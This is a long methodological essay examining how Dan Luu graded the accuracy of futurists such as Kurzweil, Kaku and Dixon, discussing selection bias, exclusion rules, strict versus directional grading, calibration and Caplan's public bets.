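# How Dan Luu scored futurists' predictions

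## What the essay set out to test, and how its people and texts were chosen

Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, published "Futurist prediction methods and accuracy" in September 2022. In this essay of about 30,000 words, he marked futurists' old predictions right or wrong. A futurist here is someone publicly known for predicting how technology and society will develop over decades. Linch (2022) posted a link to the essay on 15 September on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good.

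Luu had been reading forecasts by people who want to know what problems humanity will face in 10 to 50 years, so that they can choose work that will matter then. Hardly any of them has a track record, because a forecast that far out takes decades to come due. So he took a detour: find people whose predictions are old enough to check, learn which ways of predicting worked for them, and then see which of those ways today's forecasters use. (Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had looked at some of the old futurists too and reached a kinder verdict.)

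Luu has completed only the first part of that plan, so it would be inaccurate to cite the essay as a graded survey of current forecasters. An appendix covers a few recent analyses, but Luu otherwise put off the present-day predictors to "a future post". In August 2026 the essay still contained that promise and had no link to a sequel.

Luu's main measure is the accuracy rate, which is the share of correct predictions among those he judged scoreable. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google engineering director, scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller, John Naisbitt, Gerard K. O'Neill and Alvin Toffler got no firm percentage, because their predictions were too few, too vague or too far off. Luu found no correct predictions among the few by Fresco, Fuller and O'Neill that he could check.

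### The people

Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Picking the futurists himself would have made it easy to show that they predict badly. He still chose which people to remove from the list, and he removed six.

Luu found only song lyrics by the performance artist Laurie Anderson that supposedly foretold the September 11 attacks, and he couldn't easily find any predictions by Thorkil Kristensen in English. He dropped Arthur Harkins and David Sears because they weren't prominent enough; Wikipedia later removed Harkins's entry, and Sears had none. John Zerzan seemed to Luu to be a political writer calling for change rather than forecasting it. Stephen Hawking's statements were mostly about times too far in the future to grade, or read more like advice, such as his 2006 remark that humans need to expand to other planets.

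The most important requirement for an exclusion rule is that it not depend on how well the person predicted, and all of these reasons meet it. The reason for excluding Hawking is a bit awkward, though, because most of what Fresco and O'Neill predicted was also too far in the future to judge, and Luu kept them in. This doesn't change the three percentages, but someone repeating the exercise would do better to write the rule down before looking at the names.

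I would worry more about fame, if this were a sample of forecasters in general.

Luu explains that one becomes a renowned futurist by making 500 predictions, getting 20 right and talking about those 20. If that is how people reach Wikipedia's list, the list over-represents prolific and confident predictors, and the low accuracy rates describe them rather than everyone who thinks seriously about the coming decades. The list also leans towards optimists. Luu looked briefly and informally at well-known pessimists such as Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, and thought they were no more accurate, but he didn't score them.

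Everyone on the list did badly, so Luu had no good technique to compare with the bad ones. He therefore added some people he remembered as having been right, though he says this source is not independent and brings in "quite a few potential biases". One was Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google and whose predictions from 2004 were about half right. Another was the economist Bryan Caplan, who makes public bets. Luu also added Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s, chiefly Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold, whose memos became public through the legal case against the company. The memos give no firm dates, so Luu praised their general vision but did not give them a percentage score.

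The obvious problem with choosing people this way is survivorship bias. If you look only at those who turned out right, you can't tell skill from luck. Suppose a thousand programmers each publish nine predictions, each with an independent one-in-five chance of coming true. About twenty programmers will get five or more right by luck alone, and those are the ones readers will remember years later.

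Luu gives two reasons to think Yegge wasn't just lucky. Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, so Luu didn't just pick out a finished lucky streak. Yegge was also often right for the reasons he had given, in some detail, which is much harder to do by chance than calling a run of coin flips. Both are good kinds of evidence, and predictions made after Luu noticed Yegge are the right ones to check, but Luu doesn't say how many there were. He sampled some of Yegge's old posts without trying to find them all, and part of what impressed him was in internal Google posts that outsiders can't read, so readers have to take a fair amount on trust.

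Luu extends the point about reasons to the Microsoft executives, where selection is a bigger problem because Microsoft's success is part of what makes its memos interesting. He does mention one counterexample, Steve Ballmer, who had information as good as his predecessors' but said the iPhone had no chance of significant market share. A fair test of "deep knowledge makes for good predictions" would need many more cases like Ballmer's, from companies that weren't chosen for their success.

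Caplan's 100% score is his own tally of 23 bets won out of 23, which Luu reports without regrading. The self-scoring is less of a concern because the other party to each bet had a reason to object to a wrong result. But Caplan also chooses which bets to take, and mostly takes the safe side against people who bet rashly. Luu hasn't evaluated Caplan's reasoning, so the second reply doesn't apply to him, and Luu grants that someone using this approach would never predict a big change until it was already very likely.

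### The texts

For each futurist he chose, Luu used whichever texts were available and old enough to score, and he often stopped partway through them.

| Predictor | Text | How much Luu covered |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | The entries grouped by date |
| Fresco | *Looking Forward* (1969) | The first section and some dated claims |
| Fuller | One filmed interview | The predictions he makes in it |
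| Kaku | *Visions* (1997) | From the beginning to somewhere in the middle |
| Naisbitt | *Megatrends* | Part of the book |
| O'Neill | *2081* and *The Technology Edge* | Luu doesn't say |
| Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998) | The introduction and the chapter "Fast"; he skimmed the rest |
| Toffler | *Future Shock* (1970) | Roughly the first nine chapters |

Reading from page one is a reasonable defence against cherry-picking, which is the reason Luu gives in Kaku's case, but it doesn't make the opening a fair sample of the whole book. Dixon organised *Futurewise* around six "faces" of the future. The first, "Fast", deals heavily with phones, computers and the internet, while religion, family life and the environment come later. Dixon's 10% therefore mostly reflects his predictions about technology. He also advertises over 500 "key expectations", of which Luu scored 79. Luu skimmed the later chapters,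 judged them no better, and listed some highlights, but he rightly left these out of the percentage because he hadn't sampled them consistently or at random.

If a scorer has graded a share *f* of a book's predictions and found a rate *a*, and the rest would score at a rate *b*, then the rate for the whole book is *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*. Luu writes that the overall rate for *Visions* would probably be low even if the rest of the book were full of correct predictions, but this doesn't follow. If he had covered half of the predictions and found 3% correct, and the other half were all correct, the book would score 51.5%. The overall rate would stay under 10% only if fewer than 17% of the predictions in the unread half were correct. That may well be the case, since Kaku presumably reasons in the same way throughout, but it is a guess about Kaku that can't be confirmed from the 3% rate.

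The sample from *Visions* is also small. Luu says the 3% becomes 6% if one prediction he gave half credit gets full credit. If half a prediction is worth about three percentage points, he scored only about seventeen predictions. One more clearly correct prediction would have added about six points.

Luu stopped reading *Future Shock* because the chapters all seemed alike and the accuracy didn't look likely to improve. A scorer who stops when the results look bad, but would have read on if they had looked good, will tend to report accuracy rates that are too low. Fixing the number of chapters in advance, or choosing pages at random, would avoid this problem.

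### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

The most quoted contrast in the essay is between the 86% accuracy that Kurzweil claims and the 7% that Luu found, but Kurzweil and Luu graded different sets of predictions.

The higher figure, 86%, comes from Kurzweil (2010). *How My Predictions Are Faring* reviews 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. The 86% includes these 12 predictions, and without them the figure is 78%.

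Even the count of 147 predictions is a judgment call, because someone has to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports a self-assessment of the same book in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. That percentage also depends on how the book is divided into predictions.

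Kurzweil himself described the set accurately when he told Fortune in 2017 that the 147 predictions were about the year 2009. Other people often leave out the year. An article on technology trends for 2013, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, refers to 147 predictions made "since the 1990's", and Luu quotes the same sentence from Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis was still using the figure after the release of ChatGPT, in a newsletter titled *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*.

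Luu instead graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which he says Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. About fifteen of its sixty-odd entries concern 2009. Some forty concern 2019, and Kurzweil could hardly have graded those in 2010. The rest include a voice-activated typewriter due by 1985, which cannot have been a prediction in a book from 1999. The two scorings therefore share at most about a tenth of Kurzweil's 147 predictions.

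Even when Luu and Kurzweil graded the same prediction, the wording they graded sometimes differed. In Kurzweil's original, computers with a high-resolution display come in sizes from a ring, a pin or a credit card to a thin book, and he graded himself "essentially correct". In Wikipedia's paraphrase, people *use* personal computers of all these sizes, and Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized ones existed. The disagreement is partly about strictness and partly a result of Luu grading a paraphrase.

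Luu tested whether the list offered as evidence for the 86% figure supports it, and on his grading it doesn't come close. He also thought it extremely implausible that a fuller survey would reach 86%. The list omits some bad misses, such as the prediction that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by a year every year, but it also omits a good hit, that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000. *Assessing Kurzweil* offers a closer comparison. Its outside volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and 42% of their assessments were true or weakly true.

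Luu used archive.org to recover the version of the list that was online when the article citing it appeared. He seems to treat Diamandis as that article's author, but the opening line he quotes, about a "high-hitting track record", matches Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims the singularity will happen by 2045* (2017), which Dom Galeon and Christianna Reedy wrote. This possible mix-up changes no grades, but anyone retracing the list would need the version from March 2017.

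### Leaving other evaluations until last

As a further precaution, Luu avoided reading independent evaluations of prediction methods until he had finished his own grading and written 98% of the essay. He then read *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book on what accurate forecasters do, and mostly agreed with it, although Tetlock had studied people answering narrow questions, generally outside their own fields.

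Because Luu had not read Tetlock before scoring the predictions, the agreement between the two is some evidence for their shared conclusion. If he had, he might have looked for people with one big idea and marked them down, and the agreement would mean very little.

Luu's existing opinions could still have affected his grading. He knew whose predictions he was grading, and he had included Yegge and the Microsoft executives because he remembered them as accurate. He had also seen the claim of 86% accuracy before he checked Kurzweil's list, and by his own account he found it astounding. His expectations affected at least how thoroughly he researched the predictions. He left a few of Kurzweil's predictions about nanotechnology and flying vehicles unresolved, reasoning that the accuracy rate was already so low that they wouldn't matter. Having a second person grade the predictions with the names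 removed would have been a better check, but Luu doesn't report doing this.

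## Which statements counted as checkable predictions

Much of a futurist's book is history, advice, remarks about the present and guesses about what might happen. A scorer has to pick out the predictions that are specific enough to check and whose dates have passed. Luu never lists his rules for this step, but his comments on individual statements show at least seven reasons for leaving one out.

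| Reason for leaving it out | Example | Luu's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged with "may" | Kaku: large classes of cancer may become curable without surgery or chemotherapy | The statement is true whether or not the cures arrive |
| Too vague | Naisbitt: new information technologies will first serve old industrial tasks, then gradually create new activities | One could argue it either way |
| Date not yet reached | O'Neill: by 2081 a suitcase-sized computer will have rapid access to 100 trillion words of memory | The year is decades away |
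| Already true | Kaku: the "information highway" will probably run on optical fibre | Much of it already did in 1997 |
| A trend continuing | Dixon: mainstream television companies will lose prime-time viewers | The loss began years before the book |
| No meaningful measure | Kurzweil: by 2009 a $1,000 computer will perform a trillion calculations per second | Kurzweil didn't define the kind of calculation |
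| Grader couldn't or wouldn't check | Kurzweil: by 2009 someone will have demonstrated autonomous nanoengineered machines | He didn't know, and thought one answer wouldn't matter |

Anyone who scores other old forecasts this way will probably have to discard many of them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasts of ten or more years and found it difficult to learn much from them, because they were often too imprecise to judge, and the facts needed to check even a precise one could be hard to find.

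Naisbitt's *Megatrends* also contains a checkable prediction, unlike the vague statement in the table. He wrote that by 2000 a home computer with printer, monitor and modem should cost only about as much as the telephone, radio, recorder and television of his own day. The prediction includes a year, an object and a price for comparison, so Luu could look up a price and mark it wrong. It was the only concrete prediction Luu found in the part of the book he read.

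Futurists often write "in the 21st century" instead of giving a specific date, which makes it hard to decide when a prediction can be judged. Luu treats most of Fresco's predictions as too early to judge, even though Fresco describes such a sharp break with the 20th century that some of it should be visible by now. For Dixon, he tried to include only predictions that seemed to refer to 2022 or earlier, and he admits that Dixon's vagueness makes this difficult to get right every time. He marked wrong Dixon's prediction that lawsuits against backup companies would be a major feature of the next century, with 78 years of that century left, so he didn't give Dixon the benefit of the doubt he gave Fresco.

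A workable rule is to ask whether anything could settle a prediction before its deadline. If someone predicts that something will happen by 2028, it can come true early, but it can't be proven wrong until the deadline passes. A prediction that something will remain true for a whole period can be proven wrong as soon as it stops being true. Dixon made this second kind of prediction when he said that the sex industry would be a major driver of internet technology for the next thirty years, so Luu could reasonably mark him wrong in 2022.

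### What an exclusion does to the rate

An excluded statement is left out of the denominator of the accuracy rate. Excluding one that came true lowers the rate, and excluding one that turned out false raises it, but the sizes of these effects can differ greatly. If a predictor has *c* correct out of *n*, one more hit raises the rate by (*n* − *c*)/(*n*(*n* + 1)) and one more miss lowers it by *c*/(*n*(*n* + 1)), so the hit changes the rate (*n* − *c*)/*c* times as much as the miss.

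Kurzweil had 4 correct predictions out of 59, so another hit would change his score almost fourteen times as much as another miss. The hit would add about 1.6 percentage points, and the miss would take off about 0.1. When someone has a poor record, wrongly dropping a few misses therefore hardly affects the score, but each dropped hit is worth rechecking.

The essay's summary rounds this 4/59 (6.8%) to 7%. Luu adds that readers can include the arguable cases by using 7/62 (11.3%) instead. The numerator and denominator both rise by three, so all three added statements count as correct. He doesn't identify the three, and elsewhere he refers to "the 7 that were scored as correct", as if the larger count were the usual one.

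The choice between these figures affects how the futurists compare. Dixon got 8 of 79 right, or 10%, so Luu calls him the most accurate of the futurists he could score. If the three arguable cases were included, Kurzweil would be slightly ahead.

Kurzweil's prediction of a trillion calculations per second may be one of the three, since Luu calls it "technically true". Luu left it out because he considers peak operations a silly measure of a computer. This is a fair objection, since the total depends heavily on which operations one counts. But he gave Kurzweil credit for predicting that people could talk to their computers to give commands because that was also technically true, even though voice commands worked quite poorly in 2009. It is hard to see why the same standard shouldn't apply to the calculations prediction.

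Gaps in the grader's knowledge can affect a score even more. Luu didn't score Kaku's prediction that scientists would have sequenced the complete DNA of thousands of organisms by about 2020, because he lacked the background. He also said he wasn't qualified to judge Kaku's prediction that biology's focus would shift from sequencing genes to understanding what they do. Kaku's 3% score is based on only about seventeen predictions, so it would rise to about 13% if a biologist marked both of these correct.

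Which claims get skipped depends on the grader's background. A software engineer can grade claims about chips but has to skip some claims about genes, so the accuracy rate for a book on both subjects depends more on its claims about chips. A second grader with a different background would be the obvious remedy.

Some scorers include undecidable cases when they calculate percentages. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the volunteers could answer "cannot decide", and the published percentages count those answers. The results were 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, which leaves about 12% undecided. Excluding the undecided answers, as Luu does, would raise the 42% to 48%.

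### Predictions that were too easy

Luu refused to score Dixon's prediction about television audiences because it was "extremely boring". He also called Dixon's prediction that investors would move to cheap online brokers "extremely boring" and said that it too was already happening when the book came out, but he scored it as correct. He gave credit for a "very boring" prediction about increasingly complex investment instruments, but none for the prediction that millions of people would trade with each other through online marketplaces, because eBay alone already had two million users.

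Applying either rule consistently would change Dixon's result a little. Removing the brokers and the investment instruments would lower it from 8/79 to 6/77, or 7.8%. Adding television and online marketplaces as hits would instead raise it to 10/81, or 12.3%.

Luu also didn't count what he calls "gimmes", such as the prediction that large institutions would go on making and losing fortunes in volatile markets. Two hedge funds would be enough to make that true. If there were ten gimmes and all came true, adding them too would bring Dixon's score to 20/91, or 22%.

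There are good reasons not to want that 22%. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that anyone with plenty of obvious predictions can push an accuracy rate as high as they like, but also warned that it is very tricky to judge in hindsight what was obvious. A prediction about a trend looks boring afterwards only if it came true. Dixon predicted increasing tension between rich and poor countries without giving a rate of increase, just as he gave none for television audiences. Luu saw no particular increase and scored the prediction as a miss. If a scorer drops the trend predictions that came true and keeps the ones that failed, the accuracy rate will be too low.

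Luu doesn't systematically exclude predictions that were safe or already true. He counts Kurzweil's prediction of no global economic collapse by 2019 as correct, though he considers it about as safe as a bet can be. He also credits Kurzweil on cochlear implants, though he thinks they were arguably already in wide use in 1999. That looks generous compared with how he treats Kaku's statement about optical fibre.

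It would be better to keep the easy predictions and label them before checking how they turned out. Other commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested avoiding hindsight by comparing each prediction with what other people were predicting at the time. The scorer could then report separate accuracy rates for safe and bold predictions. Luu's figures can't be used to calculate these rates because he sorted only Kurzweil's correct predictions into boring and bold.

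### Where one prediction ends and the next begins

Kaku expected microprocessors to cost a tenth of a cent by 2020, and he based many other predictions on that price. Luu counted these as a single miss. He noted that this reduces the number of wrong predictions but shouldn't make much difference, and he seems to be right. If that miss covers ten predictions, counting them separately would lower Kaku's accuracy rate from about 3% to about 2%.

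Merging these predictions also makes sense because they all depend on one assumption. Someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in an afternoon, but nearly all of them would succeed or fail together, so they shouldn't count as a thousand pieces of evidence.

Because Kurzweil had so few hits, merging two of them affects his score more than merging several misses. Luu gave him a single, hesitant "yes" for an entry that covers both special glasses for deaf people and the wide use of cochlear implants, and said he was bundling in the implants because they were so boring. Counting them separately would have given Kurzweil another hit.

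The opposite problem arises when a scorer counts successes separately but merges related failures. Suppose a book has five groups of four predictions, and in each group the last three depend on the first. Two groups come true and three fail. Counting by group gives 2/5 and counting by statement gives 8/20, both 40%. But a scorer who counts each success separately and each failed group as one mistake gets 8 hits and 3 misses, or 73%. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected that Kurzweil might have counted this way, though nobody there showed that he had.

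The project's organiser divided *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 predictions about 2009, more than in either of Kurzweil's own counts. One was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, then wondered why they were separate, since the second seemed trivial. Another commenter replied that the two claims are independent, and a third thought the remark about local roads only clarified what Kurzweil meant. The passage scores one out of two if it is split, but zero if it is merged and read strictly. The Wikipedia list that Luu used says only that intelligent roads and driverless cars will be in use, "mostly on highways", so he had no separate statement about local roads to mark correct.

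### Hedged predictions

Luu criticises futurists for being too certain, yet he discards the statements in which they expressed doubt. This annoyed one reader at first, but the reader later decided that the criticism and the exclusion were mostly unrelated. The reader also concluded that "may" statements are worse evidence of a track record than confident predictions, which a scorer can count, or predictions with a probability attached.

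Excluding hedged statements seems right. If Kaku says a cure may arrive, we learn nothing about his judgement from whether it does. (Arb Research, which scored the predictions of three science fiction writers, did give credit for something that "may well" happen.) But the exclusion means that the accuracy rate only measures how futurists did when they sounded sure. A reader of *Visions* who paid attention to Kaku's hedges would have been less misled than his 3% suggests.

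Luu also goes too far when he counts some of Kaku's "likely" statements as unfalsifiable. "Likely" normally means a better than even chance, which a long run of failures can refute even though a single failure can't. If twenty independent events each had at least an even chance, the probability that none would happen is below one in a million. A scorer can therefore group the "likely" statements and check whether more than half came true.

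The same approach works for Toffler. In the introduction to *Future Shock*, he asks readers to understand every "will" as "probably" or "in my opinion", because adding all the proper qualifications would bury them in "an avalanche of maybes". Adding "in my opinion" changes nothing, since every prediction is somebody's opinion, and "probably" still commits him to being right more than half the time. He also asks readers to take all his dates with "a grain of judgment", which is more of a problem. If readers can move the date whenever a prediction fails, they can never mark one wrong, even his prediction that people would colonise the ocean long before 2000.

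Luu introduces a borderline statement by Fresco as a dated prediction. Fresco wrote that, with a crash programme, full automation could probably give Americans a guaranteed $100,000 a year by 1979, but added that it "probably won't be done this rapidly". The rule that excluded Kaku's "may" statements should exclude this one too. Luu gave Fresco no percentage score, so excluding it wouldn't change any of the scores.

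Stated probabilities would have allowed a calibration check, which means taking all the predictions given, say, a 70% chance and seeing whether about 70% of them came true. Suppose two forecasters each make twenty predictions, and two of each forecaster's come true, so both are 10% accurate. If one gave every prediction a 10% chance and the other gave every prediction a 90% chance, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is wildly overconfident.

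The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true prediction counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The cautious forecaster gets 0.09 and the overconfident one 0.73, while saying 50% every time would give 0.25.

Forecasters rarely put numbers on their long-range confidence, as Muehlhauser noted in a passage that *How feasible is long range forecasting* reproduces. Dixon told his readers that his expectations ranged from "inevitable" to "lower probability", but none of the predictions that Luu quotes from him has such a label. Dixon's score of 8 out of 79 may therefore mix predictions he thought certain with ones he thought merely worth preparing for.

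## How each prediction was graded, and why so strictly

Luu graded predictions "as written", so a prediction counted as correct only if the whole statement came true, as worded and on time. He mentions this rule in passing when he compares Yegge with the futurists and doesn't define it further, so readers have to infer the details from his verdicts.

Predictions that join several claims with "and" are the easiest to get wrong. Kurzweil got no credit for book-sized computers, for example, because the same entry also listed rings, pins and credit cards. He also expected both neural nets and genetic algorithms (programs that improve candidate solutions by mutating and recombining them) to be in wide use by 2019. Neural nets were, but Luu marked the prediction wrong, citing the "and". Kaku wrote that the internet would wire up the entire planet and evolve into an "intelligent planet", and Luu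 marked this wrong because of the last two words.

If a prediction has four independent parts, each with an even chance of coming true, there is a one in sixteen chance that all four will. Someone who put the same four claims in separate sentences would expect to get half of them right, so a strict score depends partly on how a writer divides claims into sentences. That seems fair when the parts make up a single picture of the future, since the writer chose to claim all of it, but less fair when a list only illustrates a range, as the rings and pins may do. Reporting how many parts came true, next to the verdict, would let readers decide for themselves.

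Claims about "all" or "most" people fail in a similar way. Kurzweil's prediction that all students would have access to computers by 2019 was a miss because it was true only in some places. His prediction that most people would own more than one PC was also a miss, since Luu thought it was probably true only of the wealthiest tenth of Americans.

### Right for the wrong reason

Dixon predicted that software would always be full of bugs. He thought programmers needed at least 20 years to make full use of the computers they had, but new chips came out in under 20 months, so programmers would always be rewriting code instead of fixing it. Luu says almost no bugs arise this way, but he still marked the prediction correct.

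Luu gave Dixon credit for predicting that home workers would back up their data online, even though the reasoning was flawed. Dixon thought backing up a two-gigabyte hard disk locally would take a thousand two-megabyte floppies, but Zip drives and tape were already available. Luu also gave him credit for predicting flat-rate worldwide calls. Dixon expected flat rates because metering a call would become too large a share of its price, but Luu's phone bill still lists every call.

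Luu calls this generous because many futurists said that a particular mechanism would make something happen, and a stricter grader would fail the prediction if the mechanism was wrong. Without these three hits, Dixon's score would fall from 8/79 to 5/79, or 6%.

The essay aimed to find out which ways of predicting work. A correct prediction with a bad explanation is weak evidence for the method behind it, so a scorer should mark the reasoning separately. When judging how often to believe Dixon, though, the correct predictions should count.

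### Where the wording and the intent disagree

Luu often asked whether the world looked the way the predictor had imagined it, even though "as written" suggests that only the wording matters. Each prediction in this table is at least arguably true if read literally, but gives a poor picture of what happened.

| Prediction | Literal case for it | Problem with the picture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
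| Kurzweil: people can talk to their computers to give commands (2009) | It was possible | It worked badly | Correct |
| Kurzweil: virtual artists emerge in all fields of the arts (2019) | Some programs made art and music | Nothing close to what he envisioned | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: people use augmented-reality glasses (2009) | Someone, somewhere, did | Pilots already had such displays in 1999 | Wrong |
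| Kurzweil: deaf people use glasses that turn speech into text (2019) | Someone, somewhere, did | Few people had them | Correct, with a question mark |
| Kaku: we will speak to our appliances and they will speak back (2020) | Some people did | He implied that everyone would | Wrong |
| Dixon: digital cameras rival film in image quality by 2020 | They did | They got there far sooner | Correct |
| Dixon: thousands of amateurs broadcast over the internet to small audiences | They did | Vastly more people did | Wrong |

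The grades for Dixon's two predictions, about cameras and amateur broadcasters, are the hardest to reconcile. In both, he got the direction of change right but underestimated its extent or speed. If that counts as an error, the camera prediction should fail too, as should his related prediction that the cameras would replace 35mm film for consumers by 2010, which would leave him with 6/79. If it doesn't, the amateur broadcaster prediction should pass, which would give him 9/79.

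Luu calls it "nonsensical" to count limited use as success for augmented reality, but passes the prediction about glasses for deaf people partly because some people were using them. Kaku's prediction about talking appliances fails only because Luu read "everyone" into a sentence that doesn't contain the word. Counting it as correct would raise Kaku's score from 3% to about 9%.

A literal reading is easier for a second person to reproduce, because people are more likely to agree on what a prediction says than on what the predictor envisioned. Reading for intent is better at keeping technicalities from deciding the grade. Either can work if the scorer chooses one beforehand. If the scorer switches between them, their opinion of the predictor can affect the grade, although in these seven cases the switching went both for and against the futurists.

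### Late arrivals

Dixon expected the 20 years from 1998 to bring more "wild cards", such as wars, nuclear accidents and plagues. Luu marked this wrong because the period didn't seem obviously wilder than the two decades before it. He added that the prediction would have sounded much better if the period had included covid, which appeared about a year too late, in December 2019.

It seems odd to treat a prediction that came true a year late the same way as Toffler's ocean colonies, which still don't exist. Someone who expects a pandemic by 2018 and gets one in 2019 has understood something about the world. For people choosing work that will matter decades from now, a one-year delay makes hardly any difference.

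Giving credit for predictions that come true late lets predictors keep moving the date. In 2001, Kurzweil set a 2011 deadline for his life-expectancy prediction. By 2016 the deadline was 2029, so it had slipped 18 years in 15 years. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* first predicted great famines in the 1970s, and he later changed this to "1970s and 1980s". A scorer can avoid this problem by giving late credit only after the event has happened, and by recording the delay.

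Kurzweil's translating telephones show why the delay matters. He predicted that in the early 2000s they would let people who speak different languages talk to each other. Luu took this to mean well before 2010, when the technology was "basically hopeless", and in 2022 he still found the translations "comically bad", though they could sort of help a tourist get around. Samsung built live translation into ordinary calls in 2024, and Google and Apple did so in 2025.

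The dated prediction is still wrong, because a phone released in 2025 doesn't change what phones could do in 2009. But the directional verdict has changed, because people can now hold a phone conversation across two languages, and Kurzweil didn't say how fluent the translation would be. "Near miss" would still be too generous, because this became possible more than 15 years after his date, a long delay for anyone who had planned around it. Directional verdicts should be dated because, unlike verdicts on expired deadlines, they can go out of date.

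Translation also gave Kurzweil one of his few hits. He predicted that by 2019 translating machines would be of much higher quality *and* routinely used in conversations. Luu passed the prediction because quality had improved since 1999, though he called it "basically meaningless" and didn't address routine use. Under Luu's own rule for "and", it should probably have failed, which would leave Kurzweil with 3/59, or 5%.

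### The scores and how firm they are

| Predictor | Score as written | Rate | Illustrative 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 4/59 | 7% | 3% to 16% |
| Dixon | 8/79 | 10% | 5% to 19% |
| Kaku | 0.5/17 (inferred) | 3% | under 1% to 23% |
| Yegge | 4.5/9 | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| Caplan | 23/23 (his own tally) | 100% | 86% to 100% |

These intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples, show how much luck alone could move each rate if the predictions were independent and randomly chosen. The predictions are neither, so the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals for Kurzweil, Dixon and Kaku overlap too much to rank the three from this data. Yegge's interval doesn't overlap with Kurzweil's or Dixon's and only just touches Kaku's.

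Kaku's fraction is inferred from his score, which doubles if his half-credited prediction gets full credit. With *h* other hits among *n* predictions, full credit would raise the score from (*h* + ½)/*n* to (*h* + 1)/*n*. That doubles it only if *h* is zero, so Kaku apparently had no other hits. Luu also gave Yegge a half point, though a rule that the whole statement must come true shouldn't produce half points.

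Dixon's total doesn't match the essay's appendix, which marks at least ten of his predictions "yes". Ten out of 79 would be 13%. Luu says he lost the text of one of the ten, and two are the closely related ones about cameras. He may have left out or merged some of these, but he doesn't explain the difference.

The effect of the rule is clearest for Yegge, whose score would rise from 4.5/9 to between 7/9 and 8/9 if he got credit for the general trend. In an earlier post, Luu had found the same nine predictions directionally correct, except the one that Lisp, a family of programming languages, would become far more popular. Yegge also predicted, for example, that Apple would outsell the older laptop makers combined. By 2010 Apple was first in the market if you include tablets, which fits the trend he predicted, but it probably wasn't ahead of all the others combined. Yegge later wrote that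 people had been "a little too generous with the scoring".

That gain of 28 to 39 percentage points comes entirely from the change in grading. A directional score for one person isn't comparable with a strict score for another, and Luu doesn't compare them. He published no directional scores for the futurists, but he called two of Kaku's misses directionally good. If both of those and the half-credited prediction get full credit, Kaku has 3/17, or 18%. This suggests that Kaku would stay far behind Yegge under a looser rule, though a proper comparison would need a directional grade for every prediction.

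### Caplan's bets

Caplan's predictions were graded differently because they were bets, and the two sides of a bet agree on the wording and deadline in advance. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so he "just survived by one month", as the statistician Andrew Gelman puts it in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*. Holding predictions to a strict deadline helped Caplan here, although it hurt Kurzweil elsewhere.

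If each of Caplan's 23 bets had been a coin flip, his chance of winning them all would have been about one in eight million. With a 90% chance of winning each bet, it would have been 9%, and he would have needed about 97% on each for a 50% chance of a perfect record. Chances that high fit his habit of taking the safe side. Gelman notes that most of the bets were at even odds, which means the people on the other side had badly misjudged them. Caplan rejects the explanation that he just takes the consensus view in *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, since he finds consensus views on interesting questions "innumerate and paranoid".

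When Caplan had won 20 out of 20 bets, he announced on Econlib that he would keep the full list on a public wiki and edit it himself. The list doesn't show how selective he is, because, as one commenter on *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* pointed out, he has apparently never said how many bets he turned down.

The 100% also leaves out bets that haven't come due. In 2014 Caplan bet the economist Yoram Bauman that average global temperatures in 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05°C above those of 2000–2014. According to Bauman's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), Caplan wins if the 15-year average is no more than 0.68°C above the 20th-century mean, but the first 11 years averaged 1.01°C above it. For Caplan to win, the last four years would have to average about a quarter of a degree below the 20th-century mean.

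Caplan is also likely to lose a bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his economics exams by January 2029. He made the bet after ChatGPT got a D on one of them. Three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, put his remaining chance of winning at 10–15%. According to Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when he accepted this one. Two losses would bring his record to 24 out of 26, or 92%, which is still excellent.

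### Luu's reasons for strictness

One reason for grading strictly is that vague claims make it easy to take credit afterwards. For example, some people say Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin because he once said that the world would get a realistic accounting system for wealth, based on energy. In the interview, he meant a system in which wealth can only increase, because energy can't be destroyed, and which makes the whole world successful. Bitcoin doesn't fit that description, so holding Fuller to his full statement rules out the claim. Strict grading doesn't help when the prediction itself is vague. A prediction that translation will be of "much higher quality" easily passes a literal test, so a scorer has to remove such predictions before grading.

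Luu also worries about futurists who make 500 predictions and advertise the 20 that came true. This is a good reason to count every prediction, but not much of a reason to grade them harshly. Those 20 hits are 4% of the total, and if a lenient grader found twice as many, the rate would be 8%, which is still a poor record.

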